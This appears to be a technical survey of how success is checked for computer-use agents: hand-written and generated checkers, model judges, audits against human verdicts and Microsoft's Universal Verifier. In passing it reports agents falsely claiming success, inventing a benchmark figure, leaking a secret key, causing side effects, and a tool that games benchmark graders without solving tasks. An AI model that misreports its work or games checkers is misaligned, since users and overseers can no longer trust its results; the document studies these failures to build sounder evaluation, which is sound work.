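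A program can't check taste or appearance by comparing stored values, because no program state records whether, for example, an edited photo looks natural. The same problem can arise with a simple diagram. In the drawing program Draw.io, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. *OpenComputer* left 17 generated tasks out of its benchmark because at least one condition required visual inspection. That is few compared with the 1,000 it kept, but the generator favoured workflows that could be checked reliably, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often office work in general needs visual checks.

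Live websites can change after the checker is written. Xie and colleagues handle changing facts, such as a citation count, by fetching the current value when the checker runs. That does not help when the site is unreachable. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, eight tasks that use Google Drive may fail to start because of network changes, and testers may leave them out. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 5 of 23 audited failures on AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, were broken tasks, with causes such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. OSWorld 2.0 avoids these problems by hosting its own versions of web services, and AndroidWorld does so by choosing apps that need no login. As a result, agents practise with fewer of these disruptions than they will face in real use.

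A checker can also reject a valid solution that nobody foresaw. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld's rigid conditions sometimes reject a legitimate alternative workflow. Looser conditions, however, can accept a wrong result. In an example from XLANG Lab, the task is to find the shortest walking route, and a checker that tests only the waypoints also accepts a driving route. For each task in OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring program, two people completed the task, and several strong agents attempted it. This process exposes many errors of both kinds, but only for solutions that one of these people or agents tried.

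Side effects are a bigger gap in these checks. The Lowell check would detect a change to the February invoice but not a deleted email. XLANG Lab wrote separate side-effect checks for some tasks and found an agent that uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret access key inside. Another agent downloaded 372 MB of audio with only 398 MB of disk space left. Agents also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, for example by using browser functions to extract an application's internal state. A checker that reads only the final state gives full credit whenever that state is correct.

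Rules also cannot grade stored trajectories, because screenshots and a list of actions contain no files or databases to query. A developer who wants to grade old runs, or fix a faulty checker and apply it again, must have kept the machine's final state. Xie and colleagues did not store a separate snapshot of each task's starting state because each would have taken gigabytes, and a training run produces many more final states than there are tasks.

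### Generating checkers at scale

Writing and testing one OSWorld check took about two hours, and building the whole benchmark took about 1,800 hours. At the benchmark's overall rate of about 4.9 hours per task, 10,000 training tasks would take nearly 49,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. Rawles and colleagues saved some effort by having a language model draft the specifications for question-answering tasks, but the drafts had missing or invented fields and needed human review.

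*OpenComputer* automates much more of the work. A coding agent finds where a program keeps its state, then writes small functions, called endpoints, that read the state through a browser's debugging port, LibreOffice's scripting interface, a database or a saved file. It tests the endpoints on the running program. Another stage proposes tasks that a user might want done, without seeing the endpoints, so that the tasks aren't limited to what is already easy to check. If checking a task requires information that the program exposes but no endpoint provides, the agent writes a new endpoint. *OpenComputer* covers 33 desktop programs, with an average of 17.7 endpoints per program and 6.9 checks per task.

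Generated checkers contain bugs, so the system looks for them by comparing the checker's verdicts with a language model's. An agent attempts some fairly easy tasks, and the system saves the final state of each run. The checker tests that state, and the language model separately judges the run from its screenshots and actions. When they disagree about a condition, the system decides which is wrong. If the checker is wrong, the coding agent may edit the checker's code and documentation, but not the task or the recorded run, and then test the same saved state again.

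One such bug concerned darktable, a photo manager. An agent had tagged three photos correctly, but the checker marked four of ten conditions as failed. It looked for the list of tags in one database file, while the current version of darktable keeps it in another. The query produced an error, which the checker counted as a failure. TimeWarp's policy prevents this mistake.

The checker and the judge disagreed on 159 of 450 trial runs. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checker and repaired 68, most in one round. On a separate set of 120 runs with human verdicts, the repairs raised agreement between checkers and people from 85.2% to 94.1%. A language model given the same checklist agreed with people on only 95 of the 120 runs (79%). The repairs helped even though the judge that prompted them was less accurate than the checkers, presumably because the system did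 not accept the judge's verdicts automatically.

The method cannot find a mistake that the checker and the judge share. The trial tasks are easy enough for the agent to complete most of them, so the method has more chances to find checks that are too strict than checks that are too lenient. One published task asks for a piano piece arranged for four instruments, with specified notes for the viola and cello. None of the nine checks listed as representative tests the pitch of a note. Two of the nine (the original file exists, and the score still has four measures in 4/4 time) are true before the agent starts. Since the reward is the share of checks that pass, an agent that did nothing would get 22% if the list were complete. *OpenComputer* uses its checkers to evaluate agents and leaves training with them to future work.

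*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a marked screenshot of the finished task instead of a program. The system explores a mobile app at random, prompts a model to suggest tasks based on the screens it reaches, and has GPT-4o carry them out. It keeps the last screenshot from each run that passes a filter. A model then picks out the interface elements that show the task is complete, such as the name of a newly saved contact, and the system marks them on the screenshot. During training, a judge receives the current screen, the actions so far and this marked reference, and decides whether the agent has reached the goal.

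Judges are much more accurate with the reference. On more than 300 AndroidWorld runs, four judge models averaged 91.5% accuracy with it, compared with 77.6% for an earlier method that uses the action history without a reference. The smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 64.4% to 90.2%. An unmarked screenshot gave 87.3%, so most of that gain came from the screenshot rather than the marks. The automatic marks were correct on 91.5% of 82 tasks, but this includes all 15 deletion tasks, which were counted as correct because they leave nothing to mark. The marks were correct on 90% of the other 67.

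Zhang and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-7B on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the full set of 116. Its success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR and to 32.8% with AndroidWorld's own checkers. That is about four more tasks with GSAR and seven with the checkers, so the hand-written rules led by only about three tasks. GSAR was also about 15% faster per training step, but only because both methods graded the agent after every action, and repeated queries to the phone are slow. A checker that ran once at the end would avoid most of that delay.

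It is less clear that the training carried over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested UI-TARS on their own set of 86 tasks, half of them used for training. It improved by 23.2 points on the training half and 8.1 points overall. That is ten more tasks completed on the training half and seven more in total, which implies that the agent completed three fewer on the other half. The same calculation for a second agent, GUI-Owl, gives one fewer.

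GSAR also stores only one final state per task, although many tasks have several acceptable final states. If the reference for the Lowell task showed the new PDF in a file manager, an agent that finished with the spreadsheet in front might fail despite completing the task correctly.

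## Auditing hand-written checks against human verdicts

A checker always gives the same verdict on the same final state, but it may consistently reject a valid solution or accept a bad one. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who grade the same runs.

### Rules and judges on web tasks

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared hand-written checks with human verdicts for web agents in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from WebArena, AssistantBench, VisualWebArena (whose tasks depend on images), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow). Six researchers who study web agents read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. They recorded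 whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. On a subset of runs that two people graded, their verdicts on success agreed 89.3% of the time.

The team set aside 196 runs for development and tested each benchmark's own rules and 12 judges on the other 1,106. The table shows the rules and four of the judges. AER and NNetNav are earlier judge designs, while the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL judges use a simpler prompt that Lù and colleagues wrote. The published rates imply that the experts counted 295 of the 1,106 runs as successes, and the last two columns are based on that count.

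| Grader | Precision | Success recall | Failed runs accepted (of 811) | Good runs rejected (of 295) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 32 | 130 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 106 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 147 | 30 |
| AER judge | 67.7% | 71.9% | 101 | 83 |
| NNetNav judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 220 | 52 |

No judge reached 70% precision, and the GPT-4o judge came closest. The rules were more precise but rejected 44% of the successful runs. The rules made 162 mistakes and the GPT-4o judge made 156, so their accuracy was almost equal. But they would affect training quite differently, because false successes usually do more harm than rejected successful runs. If an agent succeeded one time in eight and the error rates stayed the same, 67% of the runs that the rules rewarded would be real successes, compared with 48% for the judge.

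Lù and colleagues attribute the low recall of the rules to differences that don't matter to a user. In their example, the task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answers that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the rule rejects this because it accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

The rules varied widely in quality between benchmarks. On WorkArena they accepted 34 of 37 good runs and no bad ones. On WebArena they accepted only 64 of 119 good runs. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same platform as WorkArena, they accepted only 20 of 52.

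The errors also changed which agent ranked higher. According to the experts, the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%, but under the rules they scored 25.6% and 29.5%. The order also reversed on WorkArena++. On VisualWebArena, the agents tied under the rules, although the experts put GPT-4o 14 points ahead. The samples are small. Across 78 WebArena tasks, Qwen2.5-VL led by three tasks under the rules, while GPT-4o led by seven according to the experts. The GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL first on WebArena and WorkArena++. A developer who relied on the rules or the judge to choose a model for further training could have picked the weaker one.

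Lù and colleagues also examined the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and described four kinds:

- **Repeating the agent's misreading of the page.** A user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.
- **Believing a false claim of success.** After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent wrote that it had succeeded. The judge accepted this although no filter was active.
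- **Missing part of the instruction.** An agent that was told to buy a box of cereal stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge described the cereal as purchased.
- **Misunderstanding an action.** An agent found the travel time that the user had asked for, but then reported the task as infeasible instead of giving the answer. The judge passed the run because the time was visible on the screen.

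These judges run on models several generations behind the current ones, so the 70% ceiling applies to early 2025. Newer judges accept far fewer failed runs.

The expert labels are open to question too. Rosset and colleagues, who built a stricter judge at Microsoft, reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled as successes and disputed 8 of them. With so small a sample, the true share of disputed labels could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. If 8 in 30 is typical, about 79 of the 295 successes are doubtful, and the effect on the rules' scores depends on how many of those runs the rules rejected. If they rejected all of them, their recall would rise from 56% to about 76%. If they rejected doubtful runs at the same rate as the other successes, recall would stay the same but precision would fall to about 61%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of success, since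 Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines.

### Good runs among the failures

An audit takes less work if it reviews only the runs that a checker failed. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents using GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena. It tested four settings and overturned between 9 and 14 failures in each. In the best setting, completed tasks rose from 51 to 63, or from 30.9% to 38.2%. In some of the overturned runs, the agent had given the right answer in the wrong format. In others, it had made a correct change that the rule missed, or had reached the right result but then ended the run with an action that the checker did not accept.

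The corrections also removed an apparent effect of the step limit. Before the review, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to lower one agent version's score by six tasks, from 49 to 43. After the review, the scores were 58 and 57.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* covers 150 failures from five benchmarks. The checker had rejected valid work in 16 of them (10.7%), and in another 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. WorkArena again had the best result, with no wrong verdicts among 24, though a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of 10%. The audit's web runs came from AgentRewardBench, so it rechecks some of the same runs.

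The error rate of 10.7% can't be compared directly with the 44% of good runs that the rules rejected in AgentRewardBench, because the two figures have different denominators. The rules in AgentRewardBench marked 909 runs as failures, and 130 of those verdicts (14%) were wrong. When most runs fail, wrongly rejected runs can be a small share of all rejected runs but a large share of the successful ones.

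Reviewing only failures also misses every bad run that the checker accepted. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for errors in both directions and estimated that WebArena's checks overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. The causes include the keyword tests that accept padded answers and a model grader that accepts empty replies on impossible tasks. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a benchmark's average score, but not in training, where each run gets its own reward.

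Several teams have since repaired WebArena separately. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, reports a manual review that corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels. *WebArena Verified* reports auditing all 812 tasks and reducing false rejections by about 11% for the agent tested. Scores from different repaired versions are not directly comparable.

### Errors and repairs in OSWorld

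OSWorld's checks inspect the files and settings an agent leaves behind, so answer format causes fewer problems than on WebArena. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Other organisations that used the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the fixes, which took about ten people roughly two months. If they worked full time, that was more work than building the original benchmark. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

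Some checks rejected solutions that the developers had not foreseen. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The spacing of the blank line between them may also change, depending on how the agent selects the text, and either result is acceptable. Another task is to set a custom background in the code editor VS Code. XLANG Lab had marked it as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

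The team mostly changed the checkers rather than the tasks, so that new scores would stay close to the old ones. They added alternative reference answers, allowed small differences in colour, and ignored formatting such as a dollar sign when it did not affect the content. For websites, they replaced some tests of page structure with tests of the URL, because changes to page structure had been a serious problem. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, lowering one agent's Chrome score by 28 percentage points.

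After the repair, Epoch AI reviewed 361 tasks in the updated benchmark and estimated that about 10% still had serious errors. One reviewer inspected every task, and a second checked a random sample. Some checks were too strict. In one task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be noon, which the instruction does not mention. Other checks were too lenient. When a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit", the checker accepts any zoom below the starting 260%, even an unreadable 10%. Some reference answers were wrong, such as a median price stored as 24.93 that the reviewers calculated as 25.27.

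Epoch AI also found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. In a further 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed Python packages to extract contact details from documents into a spreadsheet. Full credit for this is reasonable if the user only wants the spreadsheet, but a developer who trains on these tasks may end up rewarding scripting more than skill with the interface. To teach interface use, the developer needs to block the terminal or choose tasks that scripts can't solve.

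### Checks that miss the important mistake

Office documents are harder to check because a long report can be almost entirely correct and still contain an error that makes it useless. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined 38 professional tasks from finance, law and engineering, along with tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The 38 tasks came from a computer-use training dataset belonging to Scale AI, where the researchers work. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other people's graders are weak.

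Its criticism of OSWorld 2.0 rests on two examples. In the first, an agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with a reference file and gives either 0 or 1, with no partial credit. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1, but the leading model may really have failed. In the second example, the agent schedules a meeting, and a small difference in timing or format earns the same zero as doing nothing. Whether that is too strict depends on what the instruction asked for. Two tasks out of 108 are also weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

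Scale's test of its own checkers is more informative. Scale used coding models to generate 603 programmatic checks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished work for each of the 38 tasks, so that a professional would have to reject it. The checkers failed none of the altered work. In 25 tasks the score stayed at 100%. In the other 13 a check detected the change, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Some weak checks also gave more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited original file. The results are easier to believe because they reflect poorly on Scale's own methods, but they apply to generated checkers before repair, not to the hand-written ones in OSWorld 2.0.

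Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate for the facts that matter most. If the headline number is wrong, the whole document fails, whatever it earns on the other items. Partial credit can then distinguish between documents that pass the gate. They still use a judge for qualities that a program cannot test, although it gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks. They confirmed errors in the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks by running deliberately flawed or unusual solutions through them. One checker for a data-processing task compares five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Of the suspected defects that survived a first review, 91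 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the graders of ten popular agent benchmarks could be exploited. Its auditing system, BenchJack, got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

These findings seem to contradict the web audits, which mostly found checkers that were too strict. The difference comes partly from how the researchers chose their test cases. Two of the web audits looked only at failures, and an agent that has never trained against a checker has little reason to produce the wrong solutions it would accept. Deliberately flawed solutions are designed to expose those errors. Training is more like testing with flawed solutions, because it reinforces any wrong solution the checker accepts, whether the agent found it on purpose or by accident. A checker that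 looks too strict on ordinary runs may therefore still be too lenient to train against.

### How to audit a checker

An audit should start before training, with a small set of test runs whose correct verdicts the developer already knows. Zhang and colleagues build such a set from a reference solution. The check must pass the reference and solutions that differ from it in harmless ways. It must fail an agent that does nothing, as well as near misses that skip one step or get one value slightly wrong.

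The table applies this to the Lowell invoice checker, which tests the status cell, the other cells in the workbook and the invoice numbers in the new PDF.

| Test run | Correct verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person completes the task | Accept | Accept |
| The agent does nothing | Reject | Reject |
| The agent marks Lowell's April invoice as paid | Reject | Reject |
| The PDF contains the whole workbook | Reject | Reject |
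| The PDF cuts off the amount due | Reject | **Accept** |
| The agent completes the task but also deletes an email | Reject | **Accept** |
| The agent saves with Ctrl+S instead of the menu | Accept | Accept |
| The agent also fills in the "date paid" column | Accept | **Reject** |

The checker gets three of the eight cases wrong. It accepts the incomplete PDF because it checks only for the invoice number, so the developer should add a test for the amount. Catching the deleted email requires comparing the mailbox before and after the run. For the "date paid" column, the developer has to decide what the user would want, then add an exception to the test for unchanged cells.

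If the reward is a partial score, the developer should check the score as well as the verdict. A run that does nothing should score zero, and an error that ruins the result should lower the score by far more than the few percent that Scale measured.

The developer next tests the test set by deleting one condition from the checker and rerunning all the cases. Without the condition that other cells stay the same, for example, the checker would accept a run that completes the task but also changes the February invoice. The table contains no such run, so deleting that condition would not let any bad run through, and the developer should add a run of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also run everything three times, because a verdict that changes on identical input points to a fault in the checker or the environment.

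A language model can help find suspicious cases, but someone has to run them. The model that Zhang and colleagues used on Agents' Last Exam reported 723 possible defects, and only 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. The team ran test cases for 70 suspected defects, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on their system.

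Constructed cases cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so the audit also needs real runs from the agent. People should review random samples of accepted and rejected runs without seeing the checker's verdicts. This lets the developer estimate how often the checker rewards failed runs and how often it rejects successful ones. If reviewers find no errors in 100 accepted runs, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of accepted runs were accepted wrongly. With 30 runs, the limit is about 10%.

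Gan and colleagues rank the evidence for reviewers, with the recorded state of the software first, followed by screenshots, the results of individual actions and the agent's final answer. The agent's own notes come last and can never overrule what the environment shows. Without screenshots, two model reviewers in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found only about 60% as many wrongly rejected runs.

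When a reviewer and the checker disagree, a second person should decide which one is wrong and record why. If the checker is wrong, the developer repairs it and reruns it on all the saved final states, including those it had graded correctly, since a looser rule may wrongly pass states it used to fail. Gan and colleagues recommend reporting both the original and the corrected scores. If the reviewers disagree, the instruction may be ambiguous. The developer can reword it or accept every reasonable reading, as XLANG Lab did for a task that asked the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the second header row.

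## Building a judge from a general-purpose model

A judge replaces the hand-written program with a prompt. The developer gives a general-purpose model the task instruction and a record of the run, and the model returns a verdict. One prompt can serve thousands of tasks, and the judge can grade stored runs whose files no longer exist. The judge's accuracy depends on which parts of the run the model receives, the standard set in the prompt and the kind of verdict requested.

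### From the last screenshot to the whole run

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early judge for web and phone agents. In most experiments, it received the instruction, the list of actions and only the final screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots did not help, probably because models of the time handled long inputs poorly. In one version, GPT-4V looked at the screenshot, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. In another, a small vision-language model described the screenshot and a text-only model judged from the description whether the agent had succeeded. The describing model did not see the instruction, which made it less likely to report details that fitted the task but were not on the screen.

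On Android tasks, the three better versions of the judge matched human verdicts on 90% to 93% of runs. On WebArena, they matched the benchmark's own checks on 74% to 82%. Rejecting every WebArena run would have scored higher, about 84%, because the agent passed only about 16% of the tasks. Some of the disagreement probably came from errors in the checks, which reject many good runs. Pan and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind about 10% of the correct verdicts they examined.

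The verdicts were still good enough to improve an agent. A small Android agent completed 15 of 96 test tasks. It completed about 19 after training on its own unfiltered runs, and 26 after training only on steps the judge had approved.

The last screenshot often shows only part of the task. If the Lowell run ends with the new PDF in a file manager, the final screen does not show whether the invoice is marked as paid. The evaluator in *WebVoyager* (2024) therefore receives the instruction, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, but not the list of actions. With GPT-4V as the judge, agreement with people on 300 tasks rose from 75.3% with one screenshot to 81.3% with three and 85.3% with all of them. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses the same method with the last 15 screenshots.

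WebVoyager's agents stopped after 15 steps. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested both judges on longer runs by OpenAI's Operator agent, often with more than 100 screenshots. The judges' agreement with people fell sharply as the number of steps rose, with one judge given too many images to process and the other too few.

WebJudge selects the relevant screenshots before judging a run. A model lists the key points in the instruction, then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. A final call judges the run from the key points, the action history and the screenshots that scored at least 3. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs by six web agents, compared with 79.5% for the judge of Pan and colleagues and 78.7% for WebVoyager's.

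WebJudge's prompt sets strict requirements for the agent's method as well as its results. If the user wants the cheapest item, the agent normally has to use the site's sort function. If the user asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails. On AgentRewardBench, the set of expert-labelled web runs, the o4-mini version reached 82.0% precision but accepted only 47.8% of the successful runs, even fewer than the benchmark's overly strict hand-written rules accepted.

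### The agent's own account

WebJudge does not receive the agent's closing answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents do not give one and because false claims in these answers often misled WebVoyager's evaluator. But when the user asks a question, the answer is the result the user needs. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which an agent found a list of neighbourhood maps on a New York transit site but never gave it to the user. A human annotator at first gave the run credit. A judge that does not receive the answer is likely to make the same mistake.

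A better solution is to show the judge the agent's answer but have the judge treat it as a claim that needs evidence. The judge prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instructs the model to disregard anything in the agent's final message that isn't supported by a screenshot, action or tool output. If the agent ends the Lowell task with "I saved the PDF in Documents", the judge must find the save dialog or the file in the run.

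### Rubrics and how they go wrong

A model prompted only to judge whether the agent succeeded must infer what success requires. A rubric lists the criteria. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, a judge's verdicts on single criteria agreed with human verdicts with a κ of 0.788, compared with 0.508 for a WebJudge-style verdict on the whole run. Single criteria may be easier to grade than whole runs, but whole-run verdicts that required every criterion to pass also agreed with human verdicts better than the WebJudge-style verdict did.

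*MyPCBench* (2026) uses the same grading method, with an average of 6.5 criteria per task. The judge grades each criterion in a separate call and receives every screenshot each time, so it processes about 650 images for a run with 100 screenshots.

Training needs rubrics for thousands of tasks, so a model usually has to write them. Rosset and colleagues found that models make systematic mistakes when they write rubrics. They estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their judge's improvement in agreement with people.

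Some criteria cover things the user never requested, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. The model's rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. An agent that had done nearly everything the user requested scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three phantom criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

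Other rubrics deduct points more than once for the same mistake. In one task, the user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If the last criterion requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points again. The remedy is to grade each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent had found so far. The agent then loses points only for choosing the wrong person, although the task as a whole still fails.

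A model that writes and scores the rubric in one call also tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues therefore write the rubric from the instruction alone. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the judge inspect the application or recording first, because a model unfamiliar with the software may invent requirements about files or buttons that do not exist. To limit tailoring, every mandatory criterion must still follow from the instruction, and the judge may use what it finds only to decide where to look for evidence.

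### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues combined these ideas in the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft released in April 2026. It grades a run as follows:

1. A model writes the rubric from the instruction, with a maximum number of points for each criterion. A second call checks that the criteria do not depend on one another.
2. A model scores the run using only the text of the agent's actions and claims.
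3. One call per screenshot rates its relevance to every criterion. For each criterion, the system keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and prefers later ones when ratings are tied.
4. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply and checks whether the rubric's assumptions were correct.
5. A model scores the run again with the visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
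6. A separate call looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
7. Another call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
8. A final analysis classifies each failure and identifies the step where it occurred.

The verifier scores the run twice because a model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill gaps in what the agent established. Differences between the two scores point to possible fabrications. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the page the agent had read gave 2.8%. The search for side effects caught an agent that put a car part in the shopping cart when it was asked to compare shipping costs for the part.

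The fifth and sixth steps produce a process score between 0 and 1:

process score = Σ earned points / Σ maximum points

Both sums cover only the criteria that apply. Suppose the user in the Lowell task adds, "if there's already a PDF of it there, replace it", and no such PDF exists. The rubric might then look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Find Lowell's March invoice | 2 of 2 |
| Mark it as paid and save the workbook | 4 of 4 |
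| Save a PDF of that invoice in Documents and report where it is | 3 of 4 |
| Replace the old PDF (only if there is one) | Not applicable (worth 2) |

The agent loses one point for giving a slightly wrong file name in its closing message, so it scores 9/10, or 0.90. If the inapplicable last criterion counted as a failure, the score would be 9/12, or 0.75. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success, so a good run would be marked as failed.

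### Good execution and a finished task

The process score and the outcome verdict can differ because Rosset and colleagues distinguish failures that the agent could have avoided from those it could not. A login wall, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product is uncontrollable, so an agent that reports the obstacle clearly keeps its process points. The outcome is still a failure, because the user did not get what they wanted. Choosing the wrong product, inventing a price or giving up after one attempt is controllable, so the agent loses points on both measures.

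In GRPO training on outcomes, the distinction matters mainly when an obstacle affects only some attempts at a task. If a CAPTCHA blocks four of eight attempts and the others succeed, training pushes the policy away from the actions in the blocked attempts, even if none of them was a mistake.

The process score can also be too high. If the agent in the Lowell example picked the April invoice and then handled it without error, it could lose only the two points for finding the right invoice, because each criterion is scored independently. It would score 0.8 and count as a process success. When Rosset and colleagues graded a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, 63.5% of runs reached the process threshold but only 39.9% passed the outcome verdict. Therefore, at least 37% of the runs that reached the process threshold failed the outcome verdict.

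This matters because Microsoft uses the process score to select training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents to imitate live-website runs with a process score of at least 0.8. Two further filters checked efficiency and whether the agent asked for permission before irreversible actions. A run in which the agent hits a login wall and reports it honestly is a good example to imitate, but one in which it handles the wrong invoice is not. Requiring a successful outcome as well would be safer, except when the failure was outside the agent's control.

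### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues also released CUAVerifierBench, a set of web runs with human verdicts on process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark from Xue and colleagues. The table shows outcome verdicts.

| Judge and underlying model | WebTailBench: failures accepted | WebTailBench: successes rejected | WebTailBench: κ | Online-Mind2Web: failures accepted | Online-Mind2Web: successes rejected | Online-Mind2Web: κ |
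|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failed runs, but it rejects almost a third of the good ones. That is usually a good tradeoff for training. If an agent succeeds one time in eight, 91% of the runs the Universal Verifier rewards would be real successes at its WebTailBench error rates, compared with 30% for WebJudge with o4-mini. At the Online-Mind2Web error rates, the figures would be 55% and 24%. When most runs fail, accepting 8% of failures instead of 1% greatly increases the share of rewarded runs that are failures.

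The 1% figure is probably too low. The expert who designed the verifier repeatedly tested it on the same 140 runs, so those runs are not an independent test. Based on the published rates, only 59 of them were failures. Even if the verifier had judged all 59 correctly, its true error rate on failed runs could be as high as about 5%.

The labels for the second set have a different problem, which is that annotators could change them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. They first judged each run on their own, but the table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier rejected 62% of successes and accepted 5% of failures. Its κ with those labels was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds for this set only after people have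 read its reasoning.

Some of the revisions were clearly right. One annotator had passed a run meant to find the cheapest used Porsche meeting several conditions, then read the verifier's explanation and noticed a cheaper one in the results. But 31 of the 34 changed outcome verdicts went from success to failure, in line with the verifier, and some annotators who had been right may have changed their verdicts because the written explanation sounded confident. The revised labels also disadvantage the other two judges, because the annotators never saw their reasoning. The revised set has only about 18 successes, so the 31% rejection rate comes from five or six runs.

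Both sets contain runs by only one agent, Microsoft's small Fara-7B model, and all the tasks are on the web. The same team built the verifier, wrote the labelling guidelines and released the benchmark. The comparison still has value, but a developer with a different agent should measure the error rates again.

The verifier also takes more compute to run. Grading a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, compared with one for WebVoyager's evaluator and 49 for WebJudge. A GRPO group of eight such runs would need 520 calls. Most of the calls can run in parallel, and a smaller model can rate the screenshots.

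### A better model or a better design

Rosset and colleagues ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2 to test whether the Universal Verifier's advantage came only from its stronger model. As the table shows, both judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes, and neither reached the Universal Verifier's κ. The team concluded that the advantage comes from the verifier's design.

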